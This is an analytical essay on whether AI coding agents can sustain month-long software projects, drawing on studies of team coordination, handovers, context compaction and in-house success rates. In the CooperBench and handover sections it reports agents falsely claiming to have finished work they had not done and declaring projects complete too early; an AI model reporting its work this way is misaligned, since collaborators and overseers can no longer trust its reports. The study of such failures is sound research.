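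Easy checking could help in two ways: AI companies can train models on tasks that are easy to check, and agents can test their work as they go. To separate these effects, Greenblatt compares tasks an agent can check for itself, tasks only the company can check during training, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance falls much more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third. If so, being able to run tests while working matters more than having trained on similar tasks. This is his impression, though, and he hasn't measured it. Kwa and colleagues use messiness ratings to study more systematically how the properties of tasks explain performance, but their tasks are much shorter.

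Software with a thorough test suite is usually easy to check, easy to improve in small steps and easy to divide, so the effect of any one of these properties is hard to isolate. MirrorCode comes closest to holding the checker constant, because every program in it has a running original that agents' output can be checked against. Success still fell from nearly certain on the smallest programs to zero on the largest. A good checker therefore extends what agents can do, but project size still matters.

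### Long horizons or easy division?

Someone who doubts that agents have long horizons can accept all these results and reply that the projects were easy to divide. The projects' decomposed horizon may be short, even if they would take one person many months. The C compiler fits this reply well. Each of its agents left the team after a few hours, and they made steady progress as long as the work came in separate pieces. When it didn't, they stopped making progress, and Carlini had to find new pieces for them.

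MirrorCode is a harder case for doubters because a single agent designed and wrote the whole program. But the agent may not have needed to keep all of it in mind. The program, gotree, has more than 40 commands and averages about 400 lines per command, and the agent could compare each command with the original before moving on. Some code must be shared between commands, and designing it badly would have caused problems, but failing tests would have exposed many of them immediately.

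A fair test would compare projects of equal length with equally good checkers, some easy to divide and some not. The same scaffold gained only days on Greenblatt's research task, against months on the software projects. That gap could reflect how hard the research task was to divide, but the task also needed new ideas and started from something already well optimised, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of division.

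Which explanation is right doesn't matter to a customer who wants a program translated, but it matters a great deal for the shop. If the agents succeeded because they can now keep a month's work coherent, they should be able to build the shop. If they succeeded because the work came in small, checkable pieces, somebody would first have to divide the work of building the shop into such pieces.

### Who had done the dividing

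In nearly all these projects, other people had already done much of that work. Carlini's agents took their tasks from test suites, and later from a list of other people's programs. Sumner's agents inherited 1,448 files whose boundaries were already settled. The agent that rebuilt gotree had a list of commands and a program that gave the right answer for any input. The agents in ViBench received one feature request at a time.

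The cases are good evidence that agents can do months or even years of work once it has been divided into pieces and there are checks for it, but much weaker evidence that agents can divide the work and create the checks for something new. The browser, the one project whose success people disputed, comes closest to testing that, since its planners had to divide the work themselves and Lin describes no test suite for determining when it was finished.

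An orchestrator that starts from the shop owner's wishes would have to write its own tests, as Greenblatt's agents did. If it wrongly guesses that adding an item to a basket should reserve stock, code that correctly waits for payment before reserving stock will fail its tests. Greenblatt suggests having several agents write tests independently. Disagreements between their tests would expose the wrong guess, but if all the agents guessed the same way, only the owner could correct them.

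## What is lost when several workers share one codebase

Nobody gave one agent working alone the same job and budget as the teams of agents that built the C compiler and the browser, so it's unclear what those teams lost by sharing the work. Researchers have compared teams with single agents on much smaller jobs, many of which would take a person less than an hour. Teams do badly when their members change the same code at the same time, and rather better when they take turns.

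### How short a shift people can work

The bundle view relies on an analogy with human teams, and a few experiments have tested how finely people can divide a program. In *Microtask Programming* (2014), LaToza and colleagues built CrowdCode, a system that gave each worker a small job such as writing one function or one test. CrowdCode tracked which parts of the program depended on one another and created new jobs when a change to one part affected others. Twelve workers wrote 480 lines of code and 61 tests in 14.25 hours of combined work, or about 70 minutes each.

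This suggests that the shift length *T* could be around an hour for a very small program. But the whole program took less than two working days of labour, so nobody had to remember much about it. The study tested feasibility and didn't measure how much longer the crowd took than one programmer would have.

Valentine and colleagues thought microtasks suited only goals so simple and modular that all the work could be planned in advance. In *Flash Organizations* (2017), they hired freelancers online and organised them into roles, teams and a hierarchy, all of which could change as the work went on. These groups of strangers developed software, designed a product and produced a game. Building the online shop is closer to these projects, because the owner's wishes become clear only gradually. But a freelancer could keep a role for as long as the project needed it, so we can learn little from the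 experiment about how short the shifts could be.

### Two agents and one function

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test with agents. Each of its 652 tasks asks for two new features in the same version of one of 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each get one feature and their own copy of the code. They can message each other but can't see each other's instructions or changes. Software then merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

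One task concerns Jinja, a library that fills in templates for web pages. Its `groupby` function sorts a list into groups, such as customers by city. One agent had to add an option that determines whether "CA" and "ca" belong to the same group, which they should unless the user asks otherwise. The other had to add an option to list the groups in reverse order. Both options go in the same few lines at the top of the function, which should end up like this (without the notes on data types):

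```
def sync_do_groupby(
    environment, value, attribute,
    default=None,
    case_sensitive=False,
    reverse=False,
)
```

The agents saw that their work would overlap. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options to its own copy. But it told its partner that `case_sensitive` defaults to `True` in the new function, and neither agent noticed the mistake. With that default, "CA" and "ca" form separate groups, and the first feature doesn't work as specified.

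Khatua and colleagues point out that one sentence about the default would have prevented the failure. The agents had agreed on where to make their changes but not on what the code should do. The shop's checkout and inventory agents could make the same mistake if they carefully divided up the files but never discussed when to reserve stock.

### How much the pairs lost

For comparison, Khatua and colleagues gave both features to a single agent. The percentages below come from the number of tasks each model completed.

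| Model | One agent builds both features | Two agents build one each | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

The paper also reports average losses of 30% and 41%, using different measures. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, perhaps because agents have effort to spare for coordination on easy tasks and often fail hard ones anyway.

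Lack of computing power probably doesn't explain the gap. Khatua and colleagues didn't match the total budgets, but each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take 200. Raising the limit didn't improve the results.

In the earlier formula for faults between pieces, *d* is the chance that joining a piece to the rest creates a fault. If a single agent's success rate shows what the model can do without coordination problems, GPT-5's results imply that *d* is about 42%, compared with the 2% assumed in the shop example. With 19 joins at 42% each, the shop would almost never work.

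That would be too pessimistic for a well-divided project. The researchers chose features that were likely to conflict, and their reference solutions did conflict in 77% of tasks. A good orchestrator would try to give such features to the same worker. The pairs also had no chance to test the merged program and repair it, which most software teams would do many times a day.

Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, which usually get more done when they add members, but the study didn't give the same tasks to pairs of people. Two programmers who couldn't see each other's code until an automatic merge at the end would probably struggle too.

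In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, the rate would inevitably fall somewhat because more features would have to pass. Suppose the 68.6% means that each feature has an 83% chance of working. Three features would then all work 57% of the time, and four 47% of the time. The actual decline was steeper. But if every pair of agents carried the same separate risk, the success rate with four agents would be only about 10%. So coordination problems seem to have grown faster than the team, but more slowly than the number of pairs in Brooks's formula.

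### How shared work goes wrong

The simplest failure is that two agents do the same work. In one task, an agent was adding a pattern to recognise a type of identifier written in curly braces, and warned its partner not to add one too. The partner added it anyway, but left out the braces. The merged program kept the partner's version, which failed the tests.

Agents can also rely on different versions of an interface. One agent changed a function that edited a single file so that it accepted a list of files. Its partner had been told about the change but kept using the old version in its own copy of the code, which expected one file name. After the merge, the program looked for a file whose name was the entire list.

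Other faults get through a merge that appears successful. Programmers usually combine their changes with Git, a tool that reports a conflict when two people have edited the same lines but doesn't check whether the combined program does what they wanted. Two agents working on an image library agreed that the program should turn each photo upright before cropping it. Both expected a clean merge, and Git found no conflict. But the merged function was missing the code that turned the photos, so a test that should have produced an upright photo produced a sideways one.

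False reports make such faults harder to catch. One agent promised to add two settings to part of a program and later reported that it had added both. It had added only one, and the program crashed when a test tried to use the other. Its partner couldn't check the claim because the two agents were working on separate copies of the code.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand. They attributed 42% to an agent acting as if its partner's clearly described work didn't exist, and 32% to an agent not doing what it had promised. The other 26% were communication failures, such as an agent leaving a direct question unanswered.

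Letting agents message each other didn't solve these problems. Pairs that could send messages spent up to a fifth of their steps on them but succeeded about as often as pairs that couldn't. With Git's standard merge alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 20%. With added software that resolves simple conflicts, the rate was 28% with or without messages, because the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that software could fix afterwards.

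Some kinds of message did reduce conflicts. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs when agents sent a plan in their first turn, and in 52% otherwise. In the successful runs, agents sometimes explicitly divided the files or line ranges and both confirmed the split. Khatua and colleagues also suggest pasting the first lines of a function into a message, so the partner can check its inputs and defaults without seeing the rest of the code. An orchestrator could require this of every worker on the shop.

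### One agent or several on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One set was SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real problems that users reported in open-source software.

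| Arrangement | SWE-bench tasks solved | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% | |
| Orchestrator and workers, who can also talk to each other | 51.1% | −2% |
| Orchestrator and workers | 50.6% | −3% |
| Equal agents who debate | 49.4% | −5% |
| Separate agents whose answers the system merely combines | 44.4% | −15% |

These losses are much smaller than CooperBench's, and some may be due to chance. The researchers tested each combination of model and arrangement on only 20 SWE-bench tasks, so each result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Averaging over eight models narrows the margin, but differences of one or two points still mean little.

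Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same maximum total number of steps, so each team member got fewer than a single agent did. But they report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, so the budgets weren't equal in every respect. The fixed budget also makes the comparison too narrow for a customer with money to spare, who would want to know whether extra agents can achieve something that one agent can't.

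Outside software, the results ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss. The gain, from 35% to 63% success, came on financial analysis, where an orchestrator had different agents look into news, company filings and operations, and then combined their findings. The loss came on planning tasks in the game Minecraft. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. In a team, the orchestrator split this task although it could not be usefully divided, assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check materials that every agent could already see.

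The most robust result was that extra agents helped less when a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a success rate of about 45%. This rule is a weak basis for predictions about a month of work, though it would favour teams there because most agents' success rate on month-long projects is well below 45%. Single agents in the study averaged only about seven turns per task. The rule also failed on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, where single agents had a success rate of 34% and using an orchestrator lowered success by 19%.

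Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17-fold, but this figure is an estimate, based on token use, of the extra work that errors cause. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

### Workers who take turns

Several newer systems get better results from agents that mostly work one after another. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *BOAD*, use an orchestrator that calls on specialised agents in turn, for example to find the faulty code, edit it and test the repair. They argue that an agent editing a line needs to know which line to change, but doesn't need the record of how another agent found it, and that such irrelevant material misleads models.

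BOAD automatically searches for a good team of specialist agents. In each round it picks a few, tries them together on sample problems and has a model score how much each one helped. The scores are individual because a useless specialist could otherwise look good by working alongside strong ones. BOAD favours specialists with good scores, but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried.

The resulting teams beat both a single agent and human-designed teams on SWE-bench Verified. On a set of more recent problems, a team built on a fairly small 36-billion-parameter model ranked second on the public leaderboard at the time. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier hand-designed teams had taken a lot of engineering work and brought only marginal gains. An orchestrator that divides the shop in the way that seems natural to a person may therefore divide it poorly for agents. Part of BOAD's advantage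 may also come from tuning the team on sample problems.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with equal budgets for each arrangement. An orchestrator with workers generally did best on SWE-bench. When a single agent received a plan as text, it completed the steps in order in only 12% to 25% of runs, depending on the model. Scaffolds that enforced the chosen plan raised the average success rate from 36% to 44%. Agents working alone also depart from what they said they would do, so the broken promises in CooperBench aren't purely a teamwork problem.

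Fixed instructions can cause trouble as well, because a worker may discover halfway through that its goal is wrong. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, show how long the news can take to reach the orchestrator. Suppose a worker reports only when it finishes, and a problem is equally likely to appear at any point in a run of *H* hours. The chance that the orchestrator hears about it within *δ* hours is then

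$$\Pr(\text{delay}\le\delta)=\min\left(1,\frac{\delta}{H}\right)$$

If the checkout agent learns that bank transfers take two days while working on a four-hour piece, the orchestrator has only a one-in-eight chance of finding out within half an hour. Shorter pieces would let the orchestrator find out sooner but add handovers. Feng and colleagues instead let workers pause and ask the orchestrator to change their goal, tools or budget. This raised success across research, digital assistance and software tasks by an average of 9.1% relative to the best alternative they tested.

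### Faster work and harder work

A team can finish sooner than one agent or finish something that one agent couldn't. CooperBench's figures give a rough estimate of the gain in speed. Suppose a pair takes half as long per attempt as a single agent, every attempt is independent, and both keep trying until the tests pass. A single GPT-5 agent would need 2.07 attempts on average. A pair would need 3.56, which take as long as 1.78 single-agent attempts. The pair would finish about 14% sooner but do 72% more work.

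Even this small gain depends on messages taking no time. If they take a fifth of each agent's steps, the pair finishes about 8% later than the single agent. With MiniMax-M2, the pair would be slower even if messages took no time. A team that repaired a bad merge instead of starting again would do better on both counts.

CooperBench can't show whether working in teams extends what agents can do, because its features are small. The average one changes about 52 lines, and nearly all would take a person less than four hours. For software, the best evidence that teams do extend what agents can do comes from systems like BOAD. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) list three reasons for giving work to several agents: it saves time, models do better on small, clearly specified problems, and a fresh agent isn't distracted by earlier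 mistakes. Only the first requires the agents to work simultaneously.

Claude Opus 4.8 agents used this approach to rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. Given random input, the new versions typically failed no more often than the human-written ones, though they were more likely to get stuck in endless loops. The study compares agents' code with people's code, so it doesn't show whether one agent could have done as well alone.

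A single agent can also get some of the benefits of specialisation. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of written instructions, consulted as needed, can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. That result isn't specific to software. The approach becomes less reliable as the library grows, especially if many of the instructions are similar.

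### Do the losses shrink with newer models?

In CooperBench, models that were better at coding were not better at coordinating. On the measure that adjusts for task difficulty, pairs of GPT-5 agents kept 64% of a single agent's performance, while pairs of the weakest model kept 68% and pairs of MiniMax-M2 only 46%. All of these models date from 2025, and the weakest one scored low even when working alone, so it had little to lose.

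In May, CooperBench (2026) published results from newer runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In one arrangement, the agents could share code through Git while they worked, whereas the original test isolated them. This led some pairs to copy each other's changes until both agents had the same code, with one feature included and the other missing. CooperBench reports a 32% rate of such identical patches.

In another arrangement, a lead agent combined the work. The conflict rate was 79%, but the lead resolved most conflicts. Of the remaining failures, 87% involved a broken or incomplete combination of the two features. These figures show how the newer agents fail, but not whether the gap between teams and single agents has narrowed. They suggest that much of the loss in the original experiment came from having nobody to combine the work. On a month-long project, the lead would have to do this repeatedly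 and know the earlier work well enough to notice when a new piece contradicts it.

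## Whether design and accumulated knowledge survive a handover

Workers who take turns don't overwrite each other's code, but each new one has only the code and the notes to work from. A single agent on a long project has much the same problem, because its work eventually no longer fits in its context window and it has to continue without most of its own history.

Suppose the shop's owner mentions in the first week that returned goods are often damaged, so a refund shouldn't put an item back in stock until somebody has had a day to inspect it. The agent writes a one-day delay into the code. Three weeks later, a new session gets the job of speeding up refunds. Whether it removes the delay depends on what record it has of the owner's explanation.

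### How one session passes its work to the next

The most common method is compaction, in which a model summarises its history when the context window is nearly full and then continues from the summary. The scaffold in *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this at 90% of the model's budget, and keeps the original request and the latest steps in full. But the model writes the summary before it knows which details it will need, so it could easily leave out a remark about damaged goods.

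*Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was updating Nushell, a program for typing commands to a computer. The agent had read nine source files when a summary replaced the record of its reading. In its next response it reread parts of seven of them, and later it went back to seven again. This wasted money, but the files were still there to read. An agent can't recover the owner's remark this way unless somebody wrote it in a file.

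A progress file is a more lasting record. At the end of each session the agent writes down what it did, what failed and what should come next, and the next session starts by reading the file. The agents that built Carlini's C compiler relied on such notes. But the file contains only what the agent thought worth recording, and it can be wrong. In CooperBench, agents sometimes reported work they hadn't done. Xiang and colleagues, citing Anthropic's 2025 account of scaffolds for long-running agents, also report that agents struggle to tell how far a project has got when they move to a new context window.

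The same account describes agents that declare a project finished too early. An obvious remedy is a list of every required feature with the completed ones marked, but such a list is poorly suited to recording the reasons for decisions. An entry for refunds marked "done" would not show the new session that the delay was deliberate.

Spine uses a tree of subtasks. The agent declares when it starts a subtask and when it finishes, and any subtask can contain others. When the agent closes one, it submits a short result, and the scaffold puts that result in the model's input in place of all the detailed steps. Let *Q* be everything in the input from before the subtask, *B* the messages produced during it, and *μ* the submitted result. The input then changes as follows:

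$$Q\cdot B\;\longrightarrow\;Q\cdot\mu$$

While updating the part of Nushell that interprets commands, for instance, the agent opened a smaller subtask to run some tests. When they passed, it closed that subtask and continued the update, with its earlier work on the update still in its input. When it closed the update, its input shrank from 65,815 tokens to 19,207. Because *Q* doesn't change, the model's provider can also reuse earlier computation, which lowers the price.

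The agent still chooses what to put in *μ*. If it closes the refund work with "refunds finished, all tests pass", the owner's reason disappears from the model's input, although the scaffold keeps the full record.

### What each device contributes

Xiang and colleagues compared several of these methods on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which agents make a long series of changes to the same code. It covers seven open-source projects with 98 milestones, many of which depend on earlier ones. An agent resolves a milestone if its code passes every required test. The score gives partial credit and combines how well agents add new features with how well they avoid breaking old ones. All the agents used the model GPT-5.6 Sol and ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

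| How the agent handles its history | Milestones resolved | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's own compaction | 14 of 98 | 38.1% | $681 |
| A second model trims redundant material (AgentDiet) | 12 of 98 | 36.5% | $1,099 |
| One level of subtasks, each replaced by a summary | 13 of 98 | 37.1% | $596 |
| A new agent for every subtask | 17 of 98 | 42.4% | $1,750 |
| Spine | 19 of 98 | 42.6% | $461 |

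The fourth row most closely resembles splitting a project among many workers. Agents that handed each subtask to a new agent did nearly as well as Spine but cost 3.8 times as much, partly because the parent agents put so much effort into coordinating. During one Nushell milestone, a parent issued twelve commands just to wait for other agents. On this evidence, the main drawback of using a new agent for each subtask is expense.

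The differences in the table are small and could be partly luck, since Xiang and colleagues appear to have run Spine only once on each project. Pure luck is less likely, though, because Spine resolved two to six more milestones than the usual method with each of three other models, one in Codex and two in a different scaffold. Xiang and colleagues are also testing their own invention.

To find out which parts of Spine matter, they removed one at a time on three of the projects, with three runs of each version. Adding up the averages for the three projects gives these totals:

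| Version | Milestones resolved | Input per request (tokens) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Spine | 11.3 of 38 | 60,000–78,000 | $156 |
| Subtasks can't contain other subtasks | 8.0 of 38 | 83,000–100,000 | $185 |
| No markers to show which subtasks are open | 6.7 of 38 | 118,000–129,000 | $209 |

In the last version, the scaffold still replaced finished subtasks with their results but no longer showed the model labels for the ones in progress. The model seems to have lost track of them and closed them late, so old material piled up. Telling the agent plainly where it was in the project therefore helped at least as much as the nesting.

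These experiments are an easier test than a real handover. With Spine, the same agent keeps all its messages about unfinished work and loses only the details of what it has finished. A new session that takes over a half-built checkout has neither those messages nor the details of the finished work.

Zheng and colleagues isolated the effects of two other techniques on 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a topic and editing a slide deck. Their scaffold splits a request into at most six subtasks and passes on the answer and files from each, but not the steps that led to them. At the end, a checker compares the finished product with the original request and sends any faults back for repair.

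| Devices in use | Average score (maximum 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 28 minutes |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38 minutes |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 30 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 minutes |

The final check improved the score as much as splitting did and added only a fifth as much time. It catches the kind of loss handovers cause, such as when a formatting requirement the user gave at the start never reaches the editing agent. In one task, the subtask for editing a presentation about flowers failed with a file error. The checker noticed that the presentation was missing, and the repair step made one. This worked only because the original request was written down in full. The owner's remark about damaged goods came up in conversation, so a check against the original request for a shop would miss it.

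Zheng and colleagues left the memory on throughout because the agent couldn't finish tasks without it, so their results don't show how much information the memory loses. About a third of the tasks were long enough to trigger compaction, and tasks with more rounds of compaction didn't score lower. This is mildly reassuring, but the agent took less than an hour per task on average, and a month-long project would go through far more rounds.

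### How much a newcomer lacks

Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, the people who look after a codebase, to fix the same issues, which gives a measure of how much missing context slows work. The finding comes from just five issues, and maintainers judged the contractors' solutions as they would judge a colleague's. In one issue, a script stopped because it couldn't find a chart. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. In another, a statistical procedure failed to give results their proper weights. The maintainer took 20 minutes to fix it, while the contractor took 113 and produced a solution that still needed small changes.

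*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an essay on LessWrong, compares the contractors to new hires on their first day. It estimates that a task METR counts as 50 minutes might take someone who knows the code only 3 to 10 minutes. One reader objected that this gap comes from applying months of knowledge to a job of a few minutes, whereas a month-long task leaves time to learn. The reader guessed that a newcomer would need about two months for a one-month task that requires a lot of context, or perhaps six in an especially difficult field. The essay's author agreed that the gap should narrow on longer tasks but wasn't sure that it should disappear.

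The two repairs fit the reply's explanation fairly well. The contractors needed 76 extra minutes for one and 93 for the other, although the second took the maintainer four times as long. If not knowing the code costs a fixed 85 minutes or so, then on a task that takes a maintainer *m* minutes,

$$\text{slowdown}=1+\frac{85}{m}$$

The formula gives a slowdown of 18 times on the first repair, where the measured value was 16, and 5 times on the second, where it was 6. It also predicts that a newcomer would be about a third slower on a four-hour task and less than 1% slower on the whole shop. But the time needed to learn the code surely grows with the length of the task, because a longer task involves more of the code. The reply's guess of two months for a one-month task implies a month of learning. Nobody has measured anything between these extremes, and two repairs are very little evidence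 for a formula.

The shrinking multiplier helps one worker who stays on the project much more than a series of workers who hand it over, because each newcomer has to learn the project from scratch. If that takes 85 minutes each time, the shop would take about 203 hours in eight-hour sessions and 259 in four-hour sessions, compared with 167 for one engineer. That increase is manageable, but if learning the project properly takes a month, a worker who leaves after eight hours never finishes learning it. The reply accepts that missing context will substantially reduce the usefulness of AIs with horizons of 8 to 32 hours.

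Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their milestone partly because new employees start to be useful at around that point. An AI with a one-month horizon might likewise be able to learn a codebase as an employee does and then handle work that depends on knowing it.

Agents read far faster than contractors, so for them the 85 minutes matter mainly as extra difficulty. If agents' success tracks newcomers' times, as it did in METR's experiment, and if newcomers do need a fixed 85 extra minutes, then a change that takes the shop's engineer an hour in the fourth week is about as hard for a new session as a task of nearly two and a half hours. The ratio alone suggested 5 to 18 hours. The agents in the experiment used models from 2024, though, and newer ones may be better at navigating unfamiliar code.

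### When agents build on their own changes

Mistakes also accumulate when a project goes through many sessions. If an agent designs the payment storage badly in the first session, the agent in the tenth has to work around it. SWE-Milestone tests for this by having agents keep working in the same codebase, where they have to add features without breaking what is already there.

Even the best arrangement in Xiang and colleagues' comparison resolved only 19 of the 98 milestones. This count makes the result look worse than it is, because a single failed test fails the whole milestone, but the partial score of 42.6% is still low for one of the stronger models of mid-2026. The partial score is the harmonic mean of the rates for new features and for avoiding damage, so it is closer to the lower one. For example, an agent that got 30% on new features and 75% on avoiding damage would score about 43%.

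Handovers may have caused some of the failures on the other 79 milestones, but some of those milestones may simply be hard. Separating the two causes would also require running each milestone from correct code written by people. Xiang and colleagues' comparison has no such runs, and it gives totals for each method without showing whether success declined from the first milestones to the last.

Training may make agents better at this kind of work. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) collects chains of up to five pull requests (sets of changes that programmers propose for a codebase) from open-source projects. Each later one extends or repairs an earlier one. A model works through the chain in order, and its own changes from one stage carry over into the next. The same model then compares each attempt with what the human programmers did, and only attempts that are close enough go into the training data.

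Training on just 239 of these examples raised the open model GLM-4.6's score on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that involve many tools, by 47% relative to its earlier score. Such a large gain from so little data suggests that some of the weakness on long projects may come from training on isolated tasks. But Toolathlon doesn't measure whether code remains easy to extend. The agents also received an overview of the whole chain at the start, as if the shop's owner had announced the gift cards in the first hour. Real projects seldom come with such an overview, and they have no finished human version to compare against.

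### What maintainers reject

Code can pass every test and still be hard for the next worker to build on. METR studied how often this matters to people who maintain software and reported the results in March 2026. Four active maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

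The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect one reviewer's preferences, and METR adjusted its results for this. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the share of tasks that agents solved was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when tests did.

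Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke something else, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These matter most for handovers, because whoever works on the code next inherits their faults. If half of the shop's 20 eight-hour pieces had such faults, a worker halfway through the project would be building on about five flawed pieces. But the human versions of these repairs changed only about 17 lines on average, so the rate for larger pieces could be quite different.

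METR says its result doesn't show a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. In a divided project, an orchestrator could also send each piece to a reviewing agent before accepting it, as Sumner did for Bun.

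Earlier results were worse. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's staff then examined 15 of its solutions, four of which had passed, and found none that a project could have accepted unchanged. The four that passed would have needed about 26 minutes of repair each, on tasks that took the original programmers 1.3 hours on average. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one involved much larger changes and used METR's own staff as reviewers.

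### Judgement against good reading

Based on his own work with agents, Greenblatt thinks they take in clear written records of a project very well, so handovers should take little effort. But he also finds that in many areas they have poor judgement when the right answer isn't obvious. In his experience, poor judgement is often the main obstacle on software tasks without a precise specification, and it limits the quality of the code even when the specification is good, as it did in his own trials.

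He believes agents' judgement is improving much more slowly than their general ability. He tentatively attributes this to judgement coming mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He estimates that pretraining is progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Later training on specific kinds of task can also improve judgement, but he doesn't think the improvement carries over well to other kinds. He acknowledges, however, that pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026, which would quickly remove some of these obstacles.

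METR's merge study gives this view weak support. Agents improved about 10 percentage points a year more slowly when measured by maintainers' decisions than when measured by automatic tests. But the gap was only marginally significant, and when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release, it fell to 4 points, with a margin of error several times as large. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 also points the other way, since it was mostly in code quality.

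Greenblatt's workaround for agents' poor judgement was to have them do a project much more thoroughly than a person would, including a lot of work of little value. This can uncover mistakes but is less likely to improve a design. He also suggested regular advice from a person, but found that agents weren't especially good at acting on it.

Good reading can make up for poor judgement only if the notes contain what the next worker needs, and deciding what to write down takes judgement. Recognising that an old note applies to a new request does too. The programmers in Naur's group B had the right documentation but missed its relevance.

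If the agent in the first session noted that refunds restore stock after a day because returned goods need inspection, a later agent that has to speed up refunds will probably find the note and leave the delay alone. If the note says only "restock after one day", the later agent has to decide whether the delay is still needed or just left over. It could ask the owner, but only if it notices that the note leaves this unclear.

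## How well agents do short tasks in everyday work

Splitting the shop into four-hour pieces helps only if agents can do most of them. The best agents complete most of METR's automatically scored tasks of that length. But in 2026 OpenAI and Google published much lower success rates for tasks that their own staff had given to agents at work.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If the shop consisted of 56 three-hour pieces and the October rate applied, agents would finish about 26 alone, and a person would have to step in on the other 30. The real number of interventions would probably be lower, because models have been trained on far more code for online shops than for OpenAI's in-house systems.

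OpenAI's method is much looser than METR's. Nobody timed people doing these tasks, and no common set of tests scored the results. According to OpenAI's September report, which introduced the measure, an AI agent judged whether each work session had succeeded, and the hours are estimates of how long a person would need. The charts left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If the November figures also leave them out, and a fifth of the tasks were uncertain, the success rate on all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

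OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rise since March could therefore overstate or understate how much the agents improved. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of tidy three-hour tasks and 20% of messy ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Researchers who delegate only tidy tasks will see a 70% success rate. If they come to trust the agents and delegate everything, the rate will fall to 45%, though the agents are no worse. If researchers who delegate everything learn to keep the messy tasks for themselves, the rate will rise without any improvement in the agents.

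Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Most of these estimates cover August to mid-October.

| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (all tasks) | 69% |
| Analysis (all tasks) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (all tasks) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
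| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The three broad categories come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Agents did well at monitoring and explaining, but worse at building things that other software depends on. Splitting a software project produces many building tasks of this kind. Task length may explain some of the difference, though, if monitoring tasks tend to be short.

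Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This is evidence for the high rate on technical questions, and it doesn't depend on the classifier.

### Sixteen minutes or two hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that figures like these contradict the forecasts people make from METR's chart. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The Google figure comes from a similar chart, covering a single period, that the company published when it released its Gemini Argon model. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards before calculating the task length, because some failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests or from faulty tools.

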